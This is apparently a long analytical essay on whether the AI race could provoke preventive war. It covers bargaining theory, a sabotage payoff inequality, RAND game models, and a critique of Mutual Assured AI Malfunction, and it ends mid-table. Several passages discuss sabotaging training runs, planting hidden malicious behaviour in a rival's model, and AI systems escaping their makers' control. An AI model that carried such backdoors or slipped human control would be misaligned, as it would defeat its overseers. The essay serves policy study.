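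The result depends on how large and sudden the shift is. If A's chance of winning were going to fall only from 60% to 58%, B could keep the peace by conceding this year's 10. A could then count on at least 42 more in later years, for a total of at least 52, so it would have no reason to fight.

Secrecy adds another danger, because a training run is hard to judge from outside. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that when a state can secretly build up its power, its opponent may attack without conclusive evidence, and may even attack a state that is not building up its power. They illustrated this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

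### How well AI fits the theory

Most of the debate about AI and preventive war concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Some writers believe the first state to have AGI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which Patell and Guest define as the ability to get its way across every lever of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt this is possible, but they think a government that feared it might risk nuclear war to prevent it.

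Patell and Guest explain why the leading state would struggle to make a credible promise of restraint. A promise is usually credible because the state would lose something by breaking it, such as a reputation for honesty, but a state that expected to dominate the world could do without that reputation. Even a large sum of money pledged as a guarantee might look trivial after years of AI-driven growth. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. The next president might also have different goals, or the same president might want more once more was within reach.

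They find the problem more manageable when the adversary doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. The same is true when the adversary expects to catch up in time. In any of these cases, the United States needs to offer much less reassurance.

Fearon gives one of the best reasons to think that AI does not fit his own theory. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND and Perry World House collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not let a state escape nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, and could never rehearse the operation under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command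 systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a state with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

This protects China and the United States from conquest, if Fearon is right, but not from losing markets, allies or influence. It does not protect states without nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders will act on what they believe about the technology. A government might strike to prevent an AI-enabled first strike that was never technically possible. Miles Brundage, a third contributor, warns that a state could feel an overwhelming need to attack if it thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail.

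AI makes it easier for states to misjudge who is stronger, because AI capabilities can't be counted the way missiles can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that tests of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A state could also enter a confrontation without knowing that a hidden cyber operation had already damaged its forces. Both sides might therefore expect to win.

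Sarah Kreps thinks this uncertain period is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Brundage disagrees because he believes speed makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, which both governments are reducing. If each side hid its progress in a fast race, power would shift suddenly, as the theory describes, without the clarity she hopes for.

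Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived. If so, a government that can copy its rival's best model within months has less reason to wreck the data centre that produced it. Developers who prevented theft would make their lead last longer, which is the condition under which the theory predicts that a rival will strike. That is a poor argument for leaving model weights unprotected, but it means that good security does not remove the risk of conflict.

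### When would sabotage pay?

A simple calculation shows which beliefs matter most. Suppose A is thinking of sabotaging B's project to build its next model. On average, A expects to gain from sabotage if

s·q·L > c + r·W

where

- s is the chance that the sabotage works, in the sense that it stops B from becoming dominant;
- q is the chance that B's project, left alone, would make B dominant;
- L is A's loss if that happens;
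- c is the cost of the operation;
- r is the chance that the operation leads to a war that would not have happened otherwise;
- W is the cost of that war to A.

The left side is the loss that A can expect to avoid, and the right side is the loss it can expect from acting. As an illustration, suppose L is 100 and A regards a war as half as bad, so W is 50. The operation itself is a loss of 0.1 to A, with a 30% chance of working and a 2% risk of war. If A thinks B's project has a 5% chance of bringing dominance, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.5, and the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.1. A therefore expects to gain from sabotage, even though it thinks the operation will probably fail and B's project is very unlikely to bring dominance.

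| What A believes | Benefit | Cost | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.5 | 1.1 | Yes |
| B's project has a 1% chance of bringing dominance | 0.3 | 1.1 | No |
| Nuclear weapons would spare A the worst, so L is 50 | 0.75 | 1.1 | No |
| The risk of war is 3% | 1.5 | 1.6 | No |
| War would be as bad as domination, so W is 100 | 1.5 | 2.1 | No |
| B's project has a 1% chance of bringing dominance, but war is coming anyway, so r is 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |

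The break-even value of q is about 3.7%, so A would sabotage B's project if q were 5% and leave it alone if q were 1%. No intelligence service could reliably tell those two probabilities apart for something that has never happened. A's decision therefore depends on what its leaders believe about AI, and two well-informed governments could easily reach different decisions.

q also combines several judgements, such as the three doubts that Patell and Guest describe. If A's leaders think there is a 30% chance that AI can bring dominance at all, a 50% chance that B will get there first, and a 30% chance that B would then use it against them, q is 4.5% and sabotage is worthwhile. If B could halve any one of those figures, q would fall to about 2.3% and sabotage would not be worthwhile.

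The last row of the table shows why fatalism is dangerous. A leader who believes war with B is certain thinks a first strike can't make it more likely, so even a small fear of B's model is enough reason to strike.

The calculation probably makes sabotage look better than it is. One reason is that B would normally restart a ruined run. Suppose A could stop B for certain, but only by sabotaging five runs in a row. The benefit would rise to 5, but with a 2% risk of war from each operation, the risk over all five would be almost 10%, and A's total expected loss would be about 5.3.

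The inequality also compares sabotage only with doing nothing. A could instead speed up its own project, improve its defences or restrict B's supply of chips, as the United States has done. If any of these removed much of the danger, A would gain less from sabotage.

The risk of war also depends on the model's value. If A believes that B's model could decide the contest between them, B may well believe it too, and would then fight harder to protect it. The beliefs that raise q and L should therefore raise r as well. A government is inconsistent if it believes a rival's model is decisive but expects the rival to treat its loss as a minor cyber incident. In the example, one extra percentage point of risk is enough to cancel the gain.

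### How likely is a preventive attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most direct attempt to answer this. The two RAND researchers treat AGI as a political question and ask what continued rapid progress would mean for peace. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their framework's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025). Each variable corresponds to part of the inequality.

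| Variable | Where it enters the calculation |
|---|---|
| What the expected shift in the balance of power looks like | q and L |
| How effective the preventive strategies are | s |
| What those strategies cost | c and r·W |
| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable | A lower r, and a higher L |

In the fourth variable, Burdette and Demelash include war and also the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands, as B does in the example of the 55–45 split.

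An earlier version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examined three scenarios in which pressure to act might lead to war, and concluded that the probability of war is "low in absolute terms". It also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised paper keeps both findings.

The second finding is surprising, because the theory usually concerns a weaker state striking first. One likely explanation is that a state with AGI knows the technology works, while a state without it has to act on a forecast that may be wrong, against a rival that may be about to become much stronger. The state with AGI can also use it to plan the attack, which raises the chance of success and may lower the expected cost of war. Its monopoly will end when the next country catches up, so it counts as a declining state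 under the theory. If the United States built AGI first, it might therefore be the state most tempted to strike.

Burdette and Demelash's estimate of "low" is reassuring about war, but it should not make anyone confident that covert sabotage of a training run is unlikely. Such sabotage costs far less than an air strike, and a government could think it worthwhile in circumstances where it would never consider bombing.

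They also say the odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders expect the change to be quick and the first mover's lead to last. Clark considers the opposite case, in which AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces. A state that is behind then has time to catch up and little reason to gamble, but it may not have that time if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly.

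Other analysts think conflict is much more likely. Patell and Guest put Dan Hendrycks, who helped propose MAIM, at the high end of the range of views and Burdette and Demelash at the low end. Neither view is based on past cases, because no country has yet been in this position.

### Sabotage as a prisoner's dilemma

A second RAND researcher, Root (2026), reached a bleaker result by a different method. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a game between the United States and China. The first version is a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which each player does better by choosing the hostile move whatever the other does. Both therefore choose it, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

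In Root's version, the hostile move is sabotage. The United States and China would enjoy the highest economic growth if they cooperated. But the United States is better off sabotaging China whether or not China sabotages it, and the same holds for China. The dominant equilibrium is therefore mutual sabotage, even if neither government misunderstands the other.

Root then makes the game more realistic by adding repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that come with a breakthrough. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. Repeated play has this effect even though it usually helps players in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who expects to meet the same opponent again has a reason to cooperate now. That reason weakens if one side could win outright, since the loser would then have no chance to punish it.

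Only Root's last extension to the game suggests less reason to strike first. It adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, or AI that does not do what its makers intend. These risks can create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation, because neither government can avoid them by sabotaging the other.

The model is a useful warning about what follows if the payoffs have this order, but it can't show that they do. The dilemma would disappear if retaliation outside the game, such as a trade embargo or an attack on the power grid, left the saboteur worse off than if it had held back. If the simple version of the game described the United States and China well, both should already be sabotaging each other's frontier AI projects. Neither is publicly known to have done so. They may be doing it secretly, but it is at least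 as likely that they expect sabotage to hurt them more, or AI to be less decisive, than the game implies.

Another RAND model, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the same kind of game as Root's, but it covers the choice between racing ahead and slowing down, not whether sabotage is worthwhile. It finds that incentives will favour speed until countries can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers.

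### The case for preparing to intervene

On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which treats a strike on China's AI as an option the United States should study. Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official under President Obama, wrote the report. He asks what each government would do if AGI were imminent or already existed, but he does not predict that it will arrive.

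Stokes recommends an exercise in which officials would work through an imagined crisis and decide when and how to keep China from reaching AGI. He wants Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends setting up diplomatic channels with China and finding better ways to track progress towards AGI.

Stokes considers measures ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and air strikes. He writes that a state that had fallen behind could send saboteurs or hackers against the leading state's AGI systems. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He says the military option would be the most dangerous and the most likely to end in war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama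 estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* on the French technology site Developpez.com. American agencies would have to decide which buildings to hit and with which weapons, and weigh the danger of a general war.

The best argument for doing this work now is that a government without a plan will improvise. American companies currently lead, but Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics. A president might then have only days to decide what to do. Officials who had rehearsed the decision would know which intelligence they lacked, and might discover that the attractive options do not work. Rehearsing could lead a government to decide against a strike as easily as in favor of one.

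Stealing the technology is the least dangerous of the forceful measures. It would leave China's model running, and China could hardly call such espionage unprecedented. It would also reduce the American motive for a strike, since the United States could catch up without destroying anything. Stokes warns that for decades the American intelligence services have not organised themselves to collect technological secrets.

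Stokes's judgement about cyberattacks is weaker. It fits the record of restraint so far, but that record consists mostly of mild operations, and sabotaging what both governments believed to be the most important project in the world would not be mild. His conclusion depends heavily on the word "might", and the teams that overestimated their secret cyber weapon in Schneider's war game made much the same assumption.

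Stokes also argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military strength and influence at a reasonable cost, and sometimes that would fail. He describes five ways AGI could change the balance of power, and two of them, loss of control over the AI and political upheaval at home, could hurt the state that built it. This argument is sensible, and it undermines the case for a strike. If dominance doesn't follow from AGI, the product of q and L is smaller, which shifts the inequality against sabotage. The United States would also have time to see how China used the technology before deciding what to do.

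William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, said that attacking Chinese data centres because of how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He objects to preventive attack itself, and his objection applies fully to the air strikes but less to the exercise that Stokes recommended.

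The military channel of the Chinese portal China.com blurred that distinction. On 4 September it ran a headline saying that an American think tank had proposed military strikes on Chinese data centres, and it opened the story with the words "utterly reckless". Only the summary made clear that CNAS had discussed the idea rather than proposed it. Wilkins's American headline went nearly as far. CNAS is a private organisation and Stokes has left government, but a Chinese official reading the coverage could reasonably infer that serious people in Washington are thinking about bombing China's AI industry, and plan accordingly.

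Planning in secret would avoid headlines, but Beijing might learn of the plans through espionage, without the qualifications Stokes gave in public. The government could lower that risk by also rehearsing scenarios where China or another rival intervenes against an American project. On current evidence the United States is ahead, so the arguments in the CNAS report are more likely to be used against it than by it.

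### What do leaders believe?

Because the result depends on beliefs, it matters who holds them. Analysts often describe what leaders would do as if they knew. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay that argues for MAIM, predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond with sabotage if the United States approached a monopoly on superintelligence. That prediction is a guess about how rational leaders would behave, and it comes with no evidence that either man sees AI in those terms.

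Games provide a little more evidence. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), citing a paper by the developers of a board game about the AI race, reports that in the game, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers say that this concern has grown over time. But players accept for the length of the game that such AI can arrive and will transform the world, while a real cabinet would spend much of its time arguing about whether that is true.

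The most explicit statement by a leader comes from President Trump. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States leads China and will continue to. The slogan suggests that he expects a single winner. The theory of preventive war requires both that expectation and a fear of losing, but Trump is sure of his lead and shows little such fear. Bessent, his treasury secretary, has sounded just as confident. A leader who was sure of being the single winner would race and feel no need to strike. Trump's view could change quickly if a Chinese laboratory released the best model in the world.

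In 2024, an official commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to reach AGI first. The idea that the race to AGI could be decisive has thus entered official documents, although the commission recommended building faster rather than striking rivals.

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips for years, at some cost to American companies. These controls are a preventive measure, since they aim to stop a rival from growing stronger. They are better evidence than slogans that the government takes the shift in power seriously, because they show it will accept economic losses to delay that shift. They also show that it prefers tools that carry little risk of war. The administration would need much stronger beliefs about how far AI will shift power to justify an operation against a Chinese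 training run.

The evidence suggests that China is less alarmed, or at least alarmed about different things. Stokes examined in four ways whether Beijing is pursuing AGI and found mixed evidence. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Even Chen Yixin's September warning about American models concerned attacks on infrastructure, not the balance of power.

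Some older evidence suggests that Chinese officials would not distinguish between American companies and the American state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American power. If their superiors think the same way, Beijing could read a commercial announcement by OpenAI or Anthropic as a sign of what Washington will soon be able to do.

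In May 2026, the two presidents discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Governments could still talk, as the Cold War powers did, even if they expected the loser of the AI race to be at the winner's mercy. But neither president has publicly expressed a belief that a rival's next model would be intolerable.

Leaders' beliefs about AI may change quickly, however, and the people who study these risks help to change them. Clark describes this as a trap. Governments need to understand how much powerful AI could change in order to prepare for it, but the RAND findings imply that leaders who are convinced of this are more likely to attack. Keeping leaders uninformed would not work, because AI companies tell them every week that the technology will remake the world. Advisers can do more good by including Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons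 in the same briefing as the forecasts. His argument guards against the belief that losing the race means losing everything, which a leader who has heard only the forecasts may act on.

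## Does threatening sabotage deter or provoke?

A government that fears a rival's next model has a motive to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this threat could keep the peace, because a state that expects sabotage has less reason to bid for dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI.

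### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that a state with sole control of it could overpower its rivals. They think the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months could then become too large to close.

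Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states can already wreck any frontier project. They say that data centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground, that security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax", and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They think states would threaten sabotage even without an agreed deterrence arrangement, because states also have the motive.

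This shows that the means and perhaps the motive exist, but deterrence also needs a threat the other side has heard. No government is publicly known to have threatened a rival's training run. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect that to change and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

The rest of MAIM is a plan for making sabotage less dangerous. States would respond to a threatening project in steps:

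1. Covert sabotage, such as a hidden fault that spoils a training run.
2. Open cyberattacks on the project.
3. Physical attacks on its data centres.
4. Broader hostilities, including attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each step gives the rival a chance to stop and shows that the other side will go further if it doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to tell each other which projects they would find intolerable, build data centres far from cities, and open them to inspection so that nobody attacks one that only runs a consumer service. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

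Moving data centres to remote areas shows how hard it is to make deterrence by sabotage safe. Shandler and colleagues surveyed reactions to attacks on railways and found less demand for revenge when an attack killed nobody. But such an attack is also easier to order, so the move might make strikes more likely while making each one less dangerous.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is a deliberate reference to Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. But the two arrangements work differently.

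| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To devastate the attacker's country | To wreck a project before it is finished |
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress in AI |
| What the rival loses by testing the threat | Its cities | Its project, and perhaps more |
| How likely the response is to work | Almost certain | Unknown |

MAIM requires a state to be willing to strike first at a rival that has attacked nobody, whereas nuclear deterrence requires no action until the rival has attacked. False alarms are dangerous under both, but a government that upholds MAIM has to act on forecasts as a matter of policy.

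Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference, but say that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. They compare it instead to American action against Iran's nuclear development. This is a closer parallel, but it doesn't show that sabotage keeps rivals at peace. The United States and Iran were at war within six months of the essay's publication, though the war had other causes too. Iran, unlike China, also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

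They also argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage may deter a state even if it could never prove who was responsible. The risk of losing the project can deter without attribution, but they say that early attacks can also signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, and an anonymous attack can't do that reliably. If covert sabotage passes for an engineering mistake, the victim restarts the run and learns nothing about the saboteur's limits. If the victim identifies the saboteur, its leaders have to decide how to respond.

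For the threat to prevent a race, four things have to be true:

- Rivals can see a dangerous project in time.
- They can disable it.
- Both sides understand roughly what would provoke an attack.
- The state building the project believes that the attack would come.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds two more conditions: the threatened loss must outweigh the expected gain from the project, and the leaders facing the threat must act on that comparison. MIRI is a California nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development.

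### Can rivals see a dangerous project in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states often could not tell how far a rival's AI had advanced. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine edited by Dan Hendrycks, who had co-written the proposal to deter rivals by threatening sabotage. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and better use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less money and hardware than its American counterparts.

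Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage the effort, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new model design and act too late. A government that regards the second mistake as fatal will accept many of the first. If both governments reason this way, each must also fear that the other is about to strike, which gives it a reason to strike sooner.

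Monitoring rival laboratories more closely would help, but it has dangers. A spy with enough access to judge a laboratory's progress may also be able to steal its methods. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to mislead its rivals about its progress, and if they discover the deception, they will trust its reassurances less.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think states would have time to react, since most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. If it were faster, states could set the red line at an earlier stage of development.

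The first reply is fair but incomplete. Governments could sabotage each other's projects out of fear without ever having heard of MAIM, but Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making sabotage an expected response, which would make it easier for officials to propose in a crisis. Whether that makes matters worse depends on whether the proposed inspections come first. If governments prepared the attacks but never agreed on the inspections, they would have adopted only the dangerous part of the scheme.

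Moving the line earlier is difficult because, as MIRI points out, AI systems speed up research gradually, so there may be no day on which assistance becomes automation. A developer trying to build a better programming model will probably also get one that is better at AI research. A line early enough to leave a safe margin would therefore forbid much ordinary commercial work. MIRI accepts this drawback and suggests drawing the line at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor. A line there would stop much more than a bid for dominance.

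A threat may limit behaviour even if the line that would trigger it is vague. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that the United States has never defined exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and that nobody has taken down its power grid. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that although NATO countries have no exact rule for when to shoot down Russian aircraft, Russia would probably send more across NATO borders if it knew they never would. The aircraft case is less vague in one respect, because a pilot knows which side of the border the plane is on.

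The plan is also circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that states would need those inspections first, because they cannot credibly threaten to punish something they cannot see. Espionage could initially give states the information they need, since laboratories are currently easy to spy on, but only while laboratory security stays poor.

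### Would the threat be worth obeying?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether even a believable threat of sabotage would work. They note that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by continuing and being sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

An example with invented numbers shows when a threat of sabotage could deter a rival. Suppose an AI project costs state B 5 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded, while giving up is worth 0. If state A's only response is to stop the project, B does better by trying unless A has more than a 95% chance of detecting and stopping it. If A would also inflict a further loss of 50 whenever it caught B, by attacking other targets or cutting off trade, B would do better to give up if A's chance of success were above about 63%. In this example, A can deter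 B only if its sabotage is almost certain to work or if it also threatens losses beyond the AI project.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation. MIRI notes that denial is usually more stable. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) begins as denial, but if sabotage can only delay a project, the threat will have to rely on the punishment at the top of the escalation ladder, where the danger of war is greatest.

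Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a race. A state could attach its threats to the riskiest methods, above all recursion, so that a rival continues its project more cautiously. A rival that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. If it ignored both warnings and early attacks, other governments would know how determined it was to race.

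The argument about methods is the best of these. A state gives up much less by keeping human researchers in charge than by abandoning AI, so a modest threat may be enough to make it comply. But it gives up more as automated research gets faster. If removing the humans would let a state make ten years of progress in one, keeping them would mean giving up nearly everything it wanted. Hendrycks and Khoja assume gains of that order when they argue that recursion is worth worrying about.

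They also reject Rehman and colleagues' description of the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". They argue that the bid for total dominance is unilateral and coercive, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. Each government would surely describe the other's actions this way. International law currently supports neither side, since building a model is not an armed attack and much sabotage would be unlawful.

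### Would sabotage work?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that threatening sabotage works as a deterrent. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and find that AI sabotage clearly lacks four of them and might lack the other three. For example, a nuclear strike is almost sure to succeed, whereas a developer whose data centre is sabotaged can rebuild it or move its training elsewhere.

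According to MIRI, engineers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good copy, so after sabotage they may lose only the work done since. Malicious code that destroys hardware would have to reach many kinds of machine owned by different organisations, and staff could switch the power off once they noticed. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises MIRI describes, one based on *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both continued to develop AI, but more slowly. This small sample suggests a third possibility besides deterrence and war, in which sabotage becomes routine and neither side stops developing AI.

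Erica Lonergan, whose research stresses that hacking usually has limited effects, is also unpersuaded by MAIM. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats it as an example of technologists' hype about AI and strategic stability.

However, sabotage might have effects beyond the damage it does directly. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden malicious behaviour in an American model, or simply claim that it had. The Pentagon might then not trust the model with military tasks, which matter most for dominance. Either tactic would take few resources, and restoring a saved copy would not help if nobody knew when the tampering had begun.

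The risk of nuclear retaliation may also make the threat of sabotage less credible. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would have to consider that before attacking an American data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy to show that vague threats work. If they are right, that also weakens MAIM. The White House now counts data centres as critical infrastructure, so the ambiguity that protects the power grid would also protect the AI project that MAIM requires China to be able to attack.

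In December 2025 Delaney put numbers on the argument, with China as the state threatening sabotage and the United States as the one ahead.

| Step | Delaney's estimate | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to be almost powerless if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| If so, Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China may fear escalation or expect to catch up |
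| If so, the United States backs down | About 60% | American leaders may think that giving in looks weak |

Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which Delaney treats as the chance that the MAIM dynamic slows AI development by six months or more. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and Delaney expects reasonable people to disagree.

On the same estimates, the first two steps together have a 42% chance, so there is about a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. That need not mean war, since the United States might carry on in better-protected data centres. But on these estimates, sabotage leads to defiance in two cases for every three in which it leads to a settlement. The calculation also leaves out MAIM's best outcome, in which the United States expects sabotage and never races, because the second step requires attacks to have happened.

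Hendrycks and Khoja wrote before Delaney published these estimates, but they had answered the earlier essay by Wildeford and Delaney, which argued that China was only months behind and that no decisive gap might open. They reply that a recursion could turn months into an enormous lead. They also address the doubt that governments would have the foresight to act, arguing that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI or prepare attacks on it. This is convincing about preparation, and the evidence on Volt Typhoon supports it, but it is weaker evidence that a president or party leader would order an attack.

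### If only missiles would work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, ask what would happen if frontier projects became hard to hack. Governments will probably guard these projects much more closely as the stakes rise, and developers could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in their own security. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the first two steps of the ladder, stopped working, a state that wanted to uphold MAIM could threaten only missile strikes.

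Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that deterrence could become unstable if just one relevant state lost the ability to hack its rivals' AI projects, or could still break in but not do enough damage. That state would have few other ways to protect itself.

Missiles are also a poor tool for a limited warning. A government might hit the wrong data centre because its rival had hidden the real project. Delaney adds that China apparently has no long-range missile that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear in flight. If China fired one at a data centre, American officials might have to decide before it landed whether the attack was the start of a nuclear war.

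Hendrycks and Khoja answer that hardening takes significant time and effort, which makes a project less competitive, and that a rival that hardened its project anyway, despite warnings and early attacks, would confirm its hostility. A commenter defending the paper below Wildeford and Delaney's essay went further, suggesting that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data centre before its rival finished building it. Both arguments treat hardening as a sign of bad intentions. But after Iranian strikes hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026, any owner might want thicker walls. Under MAIM, a sensible precaution against one enemy could look to another like preparation for a bid for dominance.

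Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence, which they think could buy time for safety research. They think racing also risks nuclear escalation, and they cannot say whether racing or deterrence carries the greater risk. But they doubt that deterrence would last, because algorithms and chips would continue to improve until developers no longer needed enormous data centres that a rival could find and attack. Hendrycks and Khoja mostly agree, since they present MAIM as a way to gain some years until states can verify each other's restraint.

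### What better security does to the threat

Almost everyone who worries about AI theft wants developers to protect their model weights better, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) gives some of them a reason to hesitate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that a regime based on threats of sabotage largely requires security strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing models but weak enough for rival states to monitor and disrupt each other's projects.

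That corresponds roughly to level 3 on RAND's scale, about where the security assessments reported by the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic. Delaney concludes that those who prefer MAIM to an American race should not pursue level 5. Poor security would let rivals see more and make their cyberattacks more effective, so they would be less likely to resort to missiles. But the Discord group's use of Mythos and the small firm's break-in at OpenAI suggest that the leading developers do not reliably keep out non-state intruders either, so they may already be failing the first half of the requirement.

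Better security would also remove a milder way for a rival to protect itself. The same commenter argued that stealing weights is a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between two states. A state that could no longer steal its rival's model or see how good the model was would have to choose between trusting the rival and attacking with cruder means.

Some protections guard a model's weights without hiding the project's progress, so they should alarm rivals less. A limit on how fast data can leave a network makes it hard to copy terabytes of weights but hardly hinders a spy who wants to read a one-page progress report. A rule that two people must approve access to the weights has a similar effect. Cutting a whole project off from outside networks and reducing the number of people who know about it would hide its progress as well. Governments that want to avoid alarming rivals could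 start with transfer limits and approval rules, although serious protection against a great power would probably need both kinds of measure.

Better security could also weaken MAIM. Barnett and Scher ask whether a state could sabotage a rival repeatedly, since each attack uses up a method and shows the victim what to repair. Covert options might run out, leaving only open force. They compare the problem to missile defence, which threatened nuclear deterrence by making retaliation less certain, and which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972. An equivalent treaty would have to limit how well each side could protect its AI.

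With the March strategy and NSPM-11, American policy is heading the other way. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, sets the goal of making attacks on American AI assets rarer and less severe, partly by persuading adversaries that the United States would respond. This form of deterrence protects AI projects from sabotage, whereas MAIM relies on them staying vulnerable to it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) traces a similar idea to Baum and colleagues, who suggested in 2022 that threatening to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully.

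A government can't fully deter sabotage of its AI projects and also remain restrained by the threat of it. If Washington convinces Beijing that any attack on an American data centre will bring severe retaliation, it also removes the restraint that MAIM was supposed to place on the United States. China would then have to accept whatever the United States built, or run a much greater risk to stop it. Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, has since proposed relying on mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

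### What would change their minds?

Neither side has published a test that it would accept as proof that it was wrong, but their arguments imply some.

| Question | Evidence against MAIM | Evidence against its critics |
|---|---|---|
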